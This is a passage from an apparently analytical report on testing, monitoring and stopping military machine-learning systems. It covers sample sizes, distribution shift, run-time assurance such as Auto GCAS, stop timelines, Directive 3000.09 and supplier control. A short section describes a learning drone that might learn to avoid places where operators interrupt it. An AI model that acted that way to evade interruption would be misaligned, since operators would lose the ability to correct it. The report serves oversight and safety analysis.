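| 0.01% | 29,956 |

A handy approximation is 3 divided by *p*. Each tenfold reduction in the tolerable failure rate therefore requires about ten times as many trials.

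After 299 trials without a failure, testers can state with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. This means that an aid with a failure rate of 1 per cent or more would pass such a test at most one time in twenty, which is slightly different from a 95 per cent chance that the aid is good enough.

The test can also reject good systems. An aid that fails in 0.5 per cent of cases, half the tolerable rate, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 trials without a failure, so it will usually not pass. Testers can allow one failure, but they then need 473 trials instead of 299.

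The same reasoning applies to thresholds for ordinary errors. Suppose the aid finds 90 of the 100 vehicles in a test set. It has met the required 90 per cent on that test, but its true recall could easily be 84 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its true recall is at least 90 per cent, it would have to find 96 of the 100. A programme should decide before the test whether it requires a score of 90 per cent or that level of confidence, because people waiting for the system will tend to prefer the easier rule afterwards.

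Test images are often not independent. Three hundred images might come from 30 vehicles, with ten frames of each taken seconds apart. If the aid gets either all ten frames of a vehicle right or all ten wrong, testers have run only 30 trials. If there are no failures, they can conclude that the failure rate is below about 9.5 per cent, not below 1 per cent as they could with 300 independent images.

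The trials must also represent the conditions of use. If one image in ten shows snow, a test of 299 images contains about 30 snowy ones, and a result with no failures again supports only the claim that the failure rate in snow is below about 9.5 per cent. To support a limit of 1 per cent in snow, testers need 299 images of snow. Snow, darkness, camouflage, a steep camera angle and a dirty lens, each present or absent, give 32 combinations, so testers need 9,568 images to support the same limit for every combination.

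A computer can usually run an image model on that many images overnight. Finding the images is much harder, particularly images of enemy vehicles in unusual conditions. Testers cannot fire 299 missiles for each combination, and the manual lets them use simulations if someone has checked these against reality. But simulated trials, however many testers run, cannot show how the system would behave in a kind of snow that the programmers left out.

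A pass is also weaker evidence after repeated attempts. An aid whose true recall is just under 90 per cent has about a 2 per cent chance of finding at least 96 of the 100 vehicles through luck. If developers submit twenty such versions, and their luck is independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 38 per cent. The real chance is probably lower, because versions of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Even so, testers who report every score back to the developers will gradually lose the benefit of a secret test set. The manual suggests letting the independent set grow over time, which helps if the new images are really new.

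### Why averages and smooth curves mislead

Test planners normally sample a few points and estimate what happens between them. If a radar detects an aircraft at 50 and 70 kilometres, an engineer can be fairly sure that it will also do so at 60, because the physics of radar suggests that detection changes smoothly with distance. Engineers also usually know in advance where not to expect smooth behaviour, such as when an aircraft is flying near the speed of sound.

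She has no such theory for many machine-learning models. Suppose the vehicle aid finds 92 per cent of vehicles from 1,000 metres and 88 per cent from 3,000. The figure from 2,000 metres could be 50 per cent, rather than the 90 or so she might expect, if the training set contained few images from that height. According to the guidebook, standard methods for designing experiments assume a smooth response, so they tend to overestimate how predictable these systems are and can miss their worst behaviour altogether.

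This also makes it harder to define an operating envelope, the range of conditions for which a system has been tested and approved. An aircraft's envelope can be a range of heights and speeds with clear limits. According to the guidebook, the conditions in which a machine-learning model performs badly may instead be scattered among those in which it mostly works. That makes them hard for testers to find and hard to describe briefly enough for operators to remember.

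The guidebook recommends that testers measure average and worst-case performance separately. They can estimate the average by sampling typical conditions and look for the worst case with a search. In the search, a tester or a program starts with an image that the aid handles correctly, changes it slightly, keeps whichever change makes the aid's result worse, and repeats. After a few hundred rounds, the tester may learn that a tarpaulin and a low sun together hide a lorry completely from the aid.

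Searches are good for finding failures but not for estimating how common they are, because the tester deliberately looks for cases where the model is likely to fail. If a search finds nothing, the tester may have looked in the wrong places. For some models, mathematical methods can put a firm limit on the worst possible error, and the guidebook suggests them where they apply.

### When the conditions or the system change

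Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a Defense One article summarised by Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021), gives a military example. Major General Daniel Simpson, then an Air Force intelligence official, described an experimental program for recognising missiles. The program first received data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle, and then from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly above.

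With the second sensor, Simpson said, the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time". He blamed the wrong training data. The 90 per cent in the headline was the program's own confidence in its answers. The article does not report any test in which the program was 90 per cent accurate, so the case does not show an acceptance score falling from 90 to 25 per cent.

The gap between confidence and accuracy is arguably the more worrying part. An analyst who checked only low-confidence answers might have checked very few. However, this is one official's account of one experiment, with no sample size or definition of a correct answer, so it illustrates distribution shift well but is poor evidence of how common the problem is.

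The Air Force does not seem to have published a later figure for the same program, and public reports of more recent trials often concern other tasks. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* describes a trial near Las Vegas of AI tools that match aircraft and weapons to targets. Major General Robert Claude, who represents the Space Force on the team that ran it, called the experience "eye-opening" but said it also showed the limits of AI processing. Later accuracy figures exist for Maven, but it is a different system, so they cannot show whether anyone fixed the earlier program.

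After an update, such as retraining the vehicle aid on snowy images, the count of 299 failure-free trials strictly speaking goes back to zero. In practice, testers rerun the old tests and add some for the new conditions, which is reasonable if the change was small. But they can't easily tell from the size of an update how much behaviour has changed. The manual warns that even training on exactly the same data can yield a different model each time.

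The manual calls for testing to continue after fielding. Programme managers must set out what will trigger new tests, and testers must help to detect drift, meaning a gradual change in the data, and support ways of returning to an earlier version if problems appear. This is sensible for a unit with a good data link and someone to look at the results, but a unit near the front, where conditions change fastest, may have neither.

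An enemy undermines the statistics more directly, because the sample-size calculation assumes that conditions in use resemble a random draw from the test conditions. Suppose the aid misses vehicles under one pattern of netting, which covers 1 per cent of vehicles in the test set. Its failure rate from this cause is 1 per cent when it enters service. Once the enemy discovers the weakness, it may put that netting on every vehicle, and the failure rate approaches 100 per cent even though the aid has not changed.

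For this reason the manual requires live-fire testing to include attacks on the AI itself, such as data poisoning, which corrupts the data used to build or test a model, and evasion, which alters a model's input so that it gives the wrong answer. The department has also extended its rules on conventional hacking, with new procedures reported in March for cyber testing of all its systems (Jamison, 2026, *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual*). Such tests help most against attacks that the testers have thought of, and a competent enemy will look for others.

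### Agentic systems

The vehicle aid draws boxes on an image. An agentic system pursues a goal over many steps, choosing what information to look up and which tools to use. It might take the aid's boxes, search intelligence reports for a matching unit, request another drone flight and draft three options for the commander. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, whose agents will continuously scan defence intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight".

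Can current test methods support that promise? Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 documented test practices and identified eight assumptions behind them. They found that agentic systems weaken every one:

- Testers can describe the range of possible behaviour well enough to sample it.
- They can specify the inputs.
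- The connections to other systems stay fixed.
- Behaviour is repeatable.
- Evidence stays current unless someone changes the system.
- The system's objectives stay the same.
- Results for the components carry over to the assembled system.
- People can supervise it.

A tester can choose which images to give the vehicle aid, but an agent selects its own sources, so the tester may not know beforehand what it will read. Memory also makes earlier test results outdated, because an agent that has kept notes on last week's operations is no longer quite the system that passed the test, even if nobody has updated the software.

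Component scores are also less useful when a task has many steps. If each step were right 99 per cent of the time and errors were independent, a 20-step task would go entirely right about 82 per cent of the time. But each step's output becomes the next step's input, so an early mistake about which bridge the lorries crossed can make all the later steps wrong, while another mistake might be caught at the next step and do no harm. The 82 per cent figure is therefore only a rough guide, and testers have to run whole missions to learn more.

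Richard and colleagues find the weakness in the assurance case, the structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. A programme may have a clear claim and plenty of test results, and follow every procedure, yet have no good reason to think that the fielded system will behave as the tested one did. They conclude that the documented methods cannot support broad claims about how such systems will behave.

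They think narrower claims are possible if the methods mature. Officials might approve an agent only for a defined set of missions. Testers could judge the whole sequence of steps instead of just the final answer, since an agent can reach a sound recommendation by luck. They could also give the agent the same problem a hundred times and report how much its plans differ. Engineers could add rules that software enforces while the agent runs, such as a block on sending drones across a border. Such a rule is easier to test than the agent's judgement because it either stops the request or does not.

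The paper treats fielding as a continuing decision because some evidence will come only from use. Approval would expire under stated conditions, and a named person would be responsible for the remaining uncertainty. This seems right, though a busy headquarters would have one more approval to renew, and renewal could easily become a formality.

The paper reviews documents and reports no experiments on military agents. Classified test methods may be better than the published ones. The paper also mostly leaves out human supervision, on the grounds that operators cannot calibrate their reliance on a system until its performance is stable enough to measure. But its main conclusion is modest and fits the Department of Defense's own position. The manual excludes generative AI until test procedures mature, and the department's guidebook describes the testing of generative AI as "still in its infancy".

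### The testers' reply

Testers can answer much of this by proposing better tests. The Air Force found the problem with its missile program by trying it on data from a second sensor, as a good test should. Testing with withheld data, realistic missions and deliberate attacks, and repeating the trials after each update, would catch many of the failures described above. Several of the other grounds for trust also depend on testing, because someone has to check that an off switch works or that analysts know about the snow.

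A unit choosing between a system with thorough operational tests and one with an admirable statement of principles should take the tested one. But better testing can only narrow the gap between test conditions and actual use. Testers cannot sample a future enemy's tactics. They also cannot decide how many missed vehicles are worth one mistaken strike, and someone has to make that judgement before a threshold means anything. A system can also enter service with restrictions based on what the tests left out.

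Better operational testing also needs people to plan and oversee it, and the Pentagon has fewer of them than it did. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983. The director must approve operational test plans for major programmes, and the office also issued the manual on AI. On 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). He said an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. He estimated that the cuts would save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025).

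Earlier staff counts differ. A defence official told DefenseScoop that the office had 82 civilians and 12 military personnel. A critical letter from members of Congress, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), cites GAO figures showing a fall from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30. The breakdown by area in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to 89 posts in May 2025, falling to 30 in June and rising to 45 by January 2026.

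GAO found that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests. Remaining staff told GAO that they had been given more programmes, or programmes in fields they did not know well, and that this raised the risk of troops getting weapons with undocumented shortfalls. They also had trouble getting test data for about two months when the office's support contract stopped. These are mostly the views of people whose colleagues had just lost their jobs, and GAO did not identify a faulty weapon that the office had missed because of the cuts. Former officials quoted in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025) thought the quality of the office's second opinions might suffer but safety might not, since the armed services still run the tests themselves.

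The number of programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) attributes the fall partly to completed tests, cancelled programmes, mergers and the office's own decisions that oversight was no longer necessary, so the staff cuts do not explain all of it. A more specific concern is the middle tier of acquisition, a faster route for prototyping and fielding systems. Senator Warren's letter cites GAO's finding that the office oversaw 15 of roughly 110 such efforts as of February 2026. Staff told GAO that the services could use this route to avoid some operational and live-fire tests.

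Hegseth is right that the older system was slow. GAO reported in December 2025 that the expected time to deliver a first capability averaged about 12 years across 79 major programmes. But it attributed much of the delay to unrealistic plans that testing later exposed, and compared testing to a canary in a coal mine. Cutting the tests would leave the faults in place, to be discovered in combat.

GAO proposes testing earlier and more often. It compared the department's policies with four practices of leading companies: involving testers early, testing in repeated cycles, using digital models of the product, and collecting user feedback throughout. Policies for software and urgent purchases contained some of these practices, but those for major programmes and the middle tier, which account for most spending on weapons, largely did not.

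Involving testers early matters particularly for machine learning. If testers join only once the vehicle aid is finished, they may discover that nobody collected any images of snow, and the programme must choose between a long delay and fielding the aid with a known gap. A tester at the first planning meeting could easily have asked for the images. Early involvement would probably make fielding faster, as Hegseth wants, but it takes more of the testers' time at the start.

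GAO made 13 recommendations. The department agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one, which was addressed to the Navy, according to MeriTalk. In November 2025, after seeing a draft, Hegseth ordered the department to modernise test infrastructure and streamline test requirements, but also to reduce test oversight. GAO did not assess the effect of that order. Senator Warren's office wrote in an August 2026 letter that the department had not yet addressed any of the recommendations. It also wrote that the test office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website by 31 July, which leaves allies and the public with less evidence they can inspect themselves.

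## Governability: noticing and stopping unintended behaviour

A machine-learning-enabled system will sometimes meet conditions that even careful testers left out. Governability is meant to limit the harm when this happens. Most practical experience with building governable systems comes from aviation.

### The wording of the principle

The principle that the Pentagon adopted in February 2020 requires engineers to give AI systems "the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences" and to provide "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". GovCIO Media's *Defense Department Officially Adopts AI Ethics Principles* called the adopted list "just about identical" to the 2019 proposal, but three changes to this principle affect what a programme has to build.

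The Defense Innovation Board wanted systems to avoid "unintended harm or disruption", which it said could include harm to the Defense Department's own communications and operations. The department replaced "harm or disruption" with "consequences". The new word covers more, including a drone wasting flight time, but it gives testers less idea of what to look for.

The board had also asked for "human or automated disengagement". The adopted text does not specify who or what should disengage the system, so a programme could comply by giving an operator a switch, even if the system can do damage before the operator reaches the switch. The board had singled out "escalatory" behaviour because it worried about AI systems on opposing sides reacting to each other, as in a stock-market flash crash. The adopted wording still covers this behaviour, but no longer names it as something designers should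 look for.

Neither version requires that people be able to stop every system at every moment. The board pointed out that the armed forces may already use non-AI weapons that nobody can turn off or call back after a certain point, and that a stricter rule for AI could constrain those forces. This is a fair point about an artillery shell, since gunners know roughly where it will land, but it is less convincing for a weapon that picks its target after launch, because the people who fired it may not know what it will hit.

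NATO's 2021 version adds "appropriate human-machine interaction" and asks for the ability to "take steps, such as disengagement or deactivation of systems", so switching off is one of several possible responses. This is looser than the US text but suits aircraft better, because a drone whose engine stops in flight is seldom safe. A US declaration for other states closely follows the Pentagon's wording, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*.

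### Five steps

Suppose the vehicle aid now also steers the drone, which follows any lorry it finds. To stop the drone when it goes wrong, people or software must observe what it is doing, recognise that it has left its operating envelope, have the authority to intervene and decide to do so, act through a working channel, and bring the drone to a safe state. If each of these five steps works 95 per cent of the time and failures are independent, the whole chain works only 77 per cent of the time. Raising that to 99 per cent would require each step to work about 99.8 per cent of the time.

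Engineers make a drone observable with sensors, logs and a display for the operator. They can also have each component send a regular "heartbeat" signal. If the signal stops, the component has failed. Observation often fails because the display leaves out information the operator needs. For example, it may show that the drone's height and battery level are normal, but not that ice has covered half the lens.

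Engineers add run-time monitors to detect when the drone has left its operating envelope. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts these monitors into three types. The first checks whether the operating conditions are as expected, for example that it is daytime and not snowing. The second rejects inputs that differ too much from the training data. The third looks for abnormal behaviour in the model itself, such as a bounding box that jumps between objects from frame to frame.

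*GURU* (2026), a paper on automating the engineering of mission-critical systems, notes from earlier experiments that a model's confidence scores get less accurate when the data change. Monitors that rely on those scores share this weakness, so the drone may follow a snow-covered haystack while the model's confidence score remains high. A thermometer would be a crude monitor, but it would not make the same mistake as the model.

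Before the mission, commanders write down who may stop the drone and for what reasons, and they put the control within that person's reach. This tends to fail when the analyst who sees the fault has to persuade someone more senior that it is real, or when people get into more trouble for stopping a mission than for letting it run. A supplier that can disable the software can make it even less clear who is in charge.

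The stop command needs a channel that does not depend on whatever has failed, because a stop signal that passes through a frozen program will not work. The channel could be a second radio, a separate computer or a physical switch.

The safe state depends on the vehicle. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial led by the US Air Force Research Laboratory, notes that ground vehicles and helicopters can come to rest, while fixed-wing aircraft can circle over a clear area. Such states are often safe only for a while, because a circling drone will run out of fuel and an enemy may shoot at it before then.

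### Run-time assurance in aircraft

In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out over Arizona while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed him three times to recover. The instructor had recognised the danger and had the authority to order a recovery, but he could intervene only by radio, and the student was unconscious. At about the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took over, rolled the aircraft level and pulled it up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

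Auto GCAS is an example of run-time assurance, in which a simple, verified backup controller takes over from a complex one when necessary. The complex controller can be a person, an ordinary program or a neural network. In the basic design, called the Simplex architecture, a monitor repeatedly predicts what would happen if the backup took over. A switch hands control to the backup just before it would be too late for the backup to recover, and the complex controller regains control once the danger has passed.

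The backup does not have to do the complex controller's job, a point that *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats as fundamental to the design. The F-16's backup can roll the wings level and pull up at five times the force of gravity, but it cannot fight or navigate, and engineers can check this one manoeuvre thoroughly. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers need not repeat the check when the complex controller changes. This is an advantage for machine learning, where an update can invalidate earlier performance tests.

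The monitor has to act before anything has visibly gone wrong. Consider a robot vehicle driving towards a wall at speed *v*. If its brakes slow it at a rate *a*, after a delay *t*, it needs a distance of

*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

to stop. At 20 metres per second, with braking of 5 metres per second squared and a delay of half a second, this comes to 50 metres. A vehicle 45 metres from the wall has not hit anything, but it is certain to. The monitor must therefore check whether the vehicle can still avoid a collision, and a slower monitor or a weaker brake means that it must intervene earlier.

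If a system intervenes too early, its users may turn it off. According to Hobbs and colleagues, one pilot said that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn Auto GCAS off. Its designers therefore ranked its aims as doing no harm, not interfering and preventing collisions, in that order. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they felt they had to. Based on the results, the designers decided not to count an automatic recovery as a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. Pilots can also interrupt a recovery, reduce the safety margin for low flying, or switch the system off.

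Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved, perhaps because the two pages date from different times. The Air Force is still expanding and upgrading the system, according to Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

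These rescues show that the method works when the complex controller is a human pilot. There is less evidence that it works for machine learning. In 2023 machine-learning agents flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in mock dogfights against a piloted F-16. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that safety pilots on board could disengage the AI independently but never had to during the dogfights. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, they did not have to take control in 21 earlier missions either. This suggests that the agents performed well, but it doesn't show how well the pilots would have intervened. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, a pilot would have had little more than a second to prevent a collision.

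Run-time assurance also needs a definition of danger that a simple program can check. Height above the ground and the edge of a permitted area are easy to define, but a farmer's pickup is not, because recognising one is the same problem that the vehicle aid has just got wrong. A verified controller could keep the drone inside its assigned valley but could not determine which lorry it should follow.

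The monitor and backup can fail too, so Hobbs and colleagues propose keeping the switching logic simple or proving mathematically that it works. Identical copies of a program share its faults, as *GURU* notes in discussing nuclear plants, so a spare copy of the vehicle aid would be a poor monitor for the original.

### A stop that takes too long

Suppose an armed drone picks out a vehicle and dives at it. The drone can still turn away during the first 8 seconds, but after that nobody can stop it from hitting something. The table gives invented but plausible times for stopping the drone, either by an operator at a ground station or by an onboard monitor that follows a rule chosen before the flight.

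| Stage | Operator | Monitor on board |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the problem | 3 s | 3 s |
| Radio link, both ways | 2 s | none |
| Deciding | 4 s | almost none |
| Turning away | 1 s | 1 s |
| Total | 10 s | 4 s |
| Margin before 8 s | 2 s too late | 4 s to spare |

Every stage works in this example, and a demonstration of any one of them would look fine. The drone still hits the vehicle.

The operator could decide in 2 seconds instead of 4, but this leaves no margin and barely enough time to look at the picture. The on-board monitor is fast enough, but it can stop the attack only for reasons it can check, such as the drone leaving its area or losing sight of the lorry. A longer dive of 12 seconds would give the operator 2 seconds to spare, but it would also give the enemy 4 more seconds to shoot. Asking her before the dive begins would often be best, because a delay does less harm then.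 But she would be approving only what she can see at that moment, and a bus might pull up beside the lorry during the dive.

Averages are misleading here as well. Suppose the team speeds everything up until a stop takes 7 seconds on average. If stop times are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, about one stop in four will still take more than 8 seconds. A requirement should therefore set a limit that nearly all stops must meet.

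### Lost links and busy operators

An operator cannot stop a drone after losing contact with it, so engineers have to decide before launch what it will do if the link fails. An unarmed camera drone can circle for a while and then fly home, with little lost except the pictures.

It is harder to decide what an armed drone should do when it loses its radio link. If it continues its attack, nobody can stop it, but if it breaks off, an enemy can defeat it by jamming the radio. One compromise is to let permission expire, so that the drone may attack only within a certain area and for ten minutes after last contact. This limits how far it can go wrong, but operators still cannot stop a mistake it makes within those limits while the link is down.

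A working link is little use if the operator is looking at something else. Suppose she supervises 20 drones, each drone raises an alert every ten minutes on average, and each alert takes her 20 seconds to handle. She receives two alerts a minute and is busy two-thirds of the time. If the alerts arrive at random, two in three will arrive while she is handling another, and the average wait before she looks at one will be about 20 seconds. With 30 drones, she would have no spare time and the queue would keep growing.

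In practice, the alerts are unlikely to be independent. If it starts to snow, all 20 drones may send an alert at once, and the last alert will wait more than six minutes. Commanders who want to add drones should therefore check how long alerts wait when many arrive at once, as well as how busy the operator normally is. Long quiet periods are also a problem, because people are not good at watching a screen where nothing happens.

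### When stopping does harm

Intervening can be more dangerous than the fault it is meant to correct. Auto GCAS does not pull the aircraft up during landing or aerial refuelling, when a sudden climb could kill people. It also stays inactive if a subsystem it relies on has failed, because a faulty navigation unit might cause it to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

Air defence poses the same problem on a larger scale. If a crew shuts down a defensive system because the system has misidentified one aircraft, the next incoming missile may hit the base. It would be better if the crew could stop a single engagement, or require approval for each shot, while the radar keeps working. NATO's wording allows for such partial steps more clearly than the Pentagon's does.

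People also need a way to do the work after they switch a system off. An analyst can switch off the original vehicle aid at any time, but if her headquarters has halved the number of analysts because the aid works well, most of the imagery will then go unsearched.

Systems that keep learning in service pose another difficulty, because they may learn from interruptions. A drone that earns reward only while following lorries might learn to avoid areas where operators tend to stop it. The Defense Innovation Board calls safely interrupting such systems "no easy task", although it cites research in which agents learned to behave optimally despite interruptions.

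### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US rules on stopping weapons are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, which the White House has since ordered the Pentagon to revise. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Its central requirement, unchanged since 2012, is "appropriate levels of human judgment" in using force.

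Several more specific requirements correspond to parts of the five steps:

- The system must give operators clear feedback on its status.
- It must complete an attack within the time and area that commanders and operators intended. If it cannot, it must end the attack or ask an operator before continuing.
- Trained operators must have clear procedures for activating and deactivating its functions.
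- Before fielding, someone must be monitoring for changes in the data, the environment and the way people use the system.
- Tests must show that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

The limits on time and area are well suited to run-time assurance, since a simple program can check the time and the system's position. The directive also lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure, so designers have to plan for a lost link.

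The directive does not require that an operator be able to stop every attack in progress. It has a separate category, the operator-supervised weapon, for systems that let the operator intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This phrase in effect sets a time limit for intervening but gives no figures.

Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff review most new autonomous weapons before development and before fielding. Operator-supervised weapons are exempt from these senior reviews if they defend bases, ships or vehicles against certain attacks and fire only at materiel, such as incoming missiles. For bases and crewed platforms, the attacks must be "time-critical or saturation attacks", which give an operator the least time to supervise. The restriction to materiel makes the exemption more defensible, but a weapon could still mistake an airliner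 for a missile. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior reviews for urgent military need.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, objects that the directive does not explain what level of judgment is appropriate or who decides. It prefers "meaningful human control", and notes that the 2023 text dropped several references to control that were in the 2012 version. A Pentagon official replied that the word "control" had raised questions about how it differs from judgment.

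*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes a US government statement to a United Nations expert group about an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve strikes. Such an operator controls the weapon in every detail but exercises little judgment. The paper distinguishes direct control, such as the power to override a machine, from indirect control, which comes from designing and testing the machine so that people can rely on what it will do.

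The example of the operator with 2 seconds to stop the diving drone shows that the US government is right that a stop button does not guarantee control. In 2003, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down friendly aircraft even though their crews could intervene. The drone example also supports Human Rights Watch's complaint about vagueness. If nobody has specified how long an operator needs or what she must be able to see, an official can call 2 seconds "appropriate" and no tester can prove him wrong. "Meaningful" is just as vague. Either term would be more useful with a minimum decision time for each type of attack.

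Human Rights Watch also criticises the directive for requiring tests to provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon is robust, where the older text used the word "ensure". This criticism is weaker, because no finite number of tests can ensure anything about a machine-learning model, though it would be reasonable to ask how much confidence is sufficient. The organisation has a stronger case for openness about the senior reviews. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said that no weapon had yet been required to go through one, and in January 2023 an official declined to say whether any had done so since.

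### Testing whether people can stop it

Governability and performance overlap, because the ability to stop a system is itself a function whose performance testers can measure. They can cover a drone's lens, cut its radio link or feed it images of snow, then record how often an operator or automated monitor detects the problem, how long the stop takes and where the drone ends up. They also need to count false alarms during normal flights. If officials want 99 per cent of stops to finish within 8 seconds, the same sample-size calculation used for acceptance tests shows that testers need 299 stops in a row within that limit.

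Testing of Auto GCAS, which ended in 2010, included 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure, according to the US Air Force's Air Combat Command. If the recoveries were independent, this would support 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 0.18 per cent fail. Recoveries on the same flight share an aircraft, a pilot and the weather, so a more cautious tester might count each flight as one trial, which raises the limit to about 2.9 per cent.

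Testers should also try to defeat the safeguard. In September 2024, X-62A pilots deliberately pushed against the limits set by Guardrails, a run-time assurance system that blends a backup controller's commands with the pilot's. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that the system passed all 14 test points. Because the pilots were human, the result is little evidence of how a neural network might behave, but deliberate abuse by a test pilot is still a fairly demanding test.

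*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) plans a hypothetical flight in which an aircraft controlled by a neural network joins another in formation. The flight's safeguards are a run-time assurance system, the aircraft's own safety cut-outs and a human safety pilot. Some tests would replace the network with a scripted controller, which is sensible because a script can steer towards the other aircraft on demand, while testers might wait months for the network to do so.

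Operators are harder to test because one who knows a fault is coming will react faster than one in the fifth hour of a quiet shift. Testers should therefore insert some faults without warning during ordinary exercises.

When the limit is physical, the stop function is easier to test than the vehicle aid. Testers need to cover the heights, speeds and angles from which the backup must recover, and they know the physics that connects them. They lose this advantage when the monitor is itself a learned model that has to detect unfamiliar images. Like the aid, such a monitor can fail in a kind of snow that nobody photographed, so it needs an equally varied test set.

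## Who may restrict or disable a fielded system

Even when a drone has a working stop switch, people may disagree about who may press it. Suppose a supplier licenses the vehicle aid only for marking vehicles, but a commander wants an armed drone to dive at whatever the aid marks. The operator thinks the marks are poor that day, and the supplier considers its model unfit for the job. The commander has lawful orders to attack, and the legislature has never passed a law on such use. Each of them has some control over the system, and they can easily disagree about how it should be used.

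### Operator, commander, supplier and legislature

A drone's operator can act within seconds and sees its sensor feed, but she knows little about the wider operation and has to follow orders. Her commander knows more about the mission and is accountable for the result. The supplier knows how its engineers trained the model and may have seen it fail for other customers, but it usually knows much less about the mission. A legislature is too slow to stop a drone, but it can ban a use for all suppliers and commanders.

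A supplier can restrict a system in several ways, which differ a good deal in practice:

| Method | When it takes effect | How the military can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Contract term forbidding a use | When someone enforces it, perhaps in court | By reading the contract |
| Training that makes a model refuse some requests | Whenever a user makes such a request | By testing, which may miss some refusals |
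| Update that changes the model | On installation | By testing the new version first |
| Remote switch, or control of the servers | At once | Perhaps only when it happens |

If the vehicle aid runs on the drone's own computer, with no link to the supplier, the supplier cannot switch it off mid-flight. But any refusals that came from its training will remain.

The operator's role may be shrinking. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it, according to a Bloomberg report carried in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes humans as initiating actions in current practice, but envisions future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". An operator who only monitors can still stop an attack if she notices the mistake in time.

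### Memorandum 11

President Trump addressed the supplier's power directly on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), or Memorandum 11, applies to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role. Its policy has four pillars:

- Adoption: agencies remove unnecessary barriers and give staff the most advanced models without delay.
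- Adaptation: they use commercial or open-source AI from a range of suppliers, fitted to its intended use, and build their own where commercial products are unsuitable.
- Assurance: they ensure that AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and operates in accordance with law and policy.
- Accountability: commanders and agency heads answer for keeping AI use within constitutional and privacy protections. Agencies may not use AI for unlawful surveillance, censorship or embedding ideological bias.

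Under assurance, a reliable system is defined as one that performs as required under given conditions. A robust system maintains a level of performance in varied circumstances, including some outside its intended operating conditions. The Pentagon left robustness out of its own principles in 2020. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives.

Controllability means being able to monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". This covers more than switching the system off, but the definition does not specify who takes the action or how quickly.

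Under the same pillar, agencies must ensure that no company or adversary, whatever its intentions, "possesses the capability to prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system on which troops depend. A company also may not materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

This has an obvious military justification, since a headquarters that plans around a model could be in serious trouble if the supplier withdrew it during a battle, or if a hacker took over the supplier's means of withdrawing it. But the supplier may also be the first to discover that an update has made the vehicle aid mark ambulances. Under Memorandum 11 it would have to persuade the government to act, so it needs to be able to reach someone in government with the authority to suspend the system.

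The wording is less clear about refusals. A model that refuses to draft an attack plan "prevents use" in one sense, but nobody has disabled it, and the buyer may have known about the refusal before signing the contract. Officials could read the prohibition as covering only what a supplier does after delivery, or as banning any trained refusal that the government has not accepted.

As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act in ways inconsistent with these policies. Agencies can grant waivers of up to a year, for reasons such as urgent operations or testing, but must report each waiver to two White House advisers within 30 days. The memorandum creates no rights enforceable in court against the government, so a company or soldier could not use it to sue over a system they thought was not "robust".

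### The revision of Directive 3000.09

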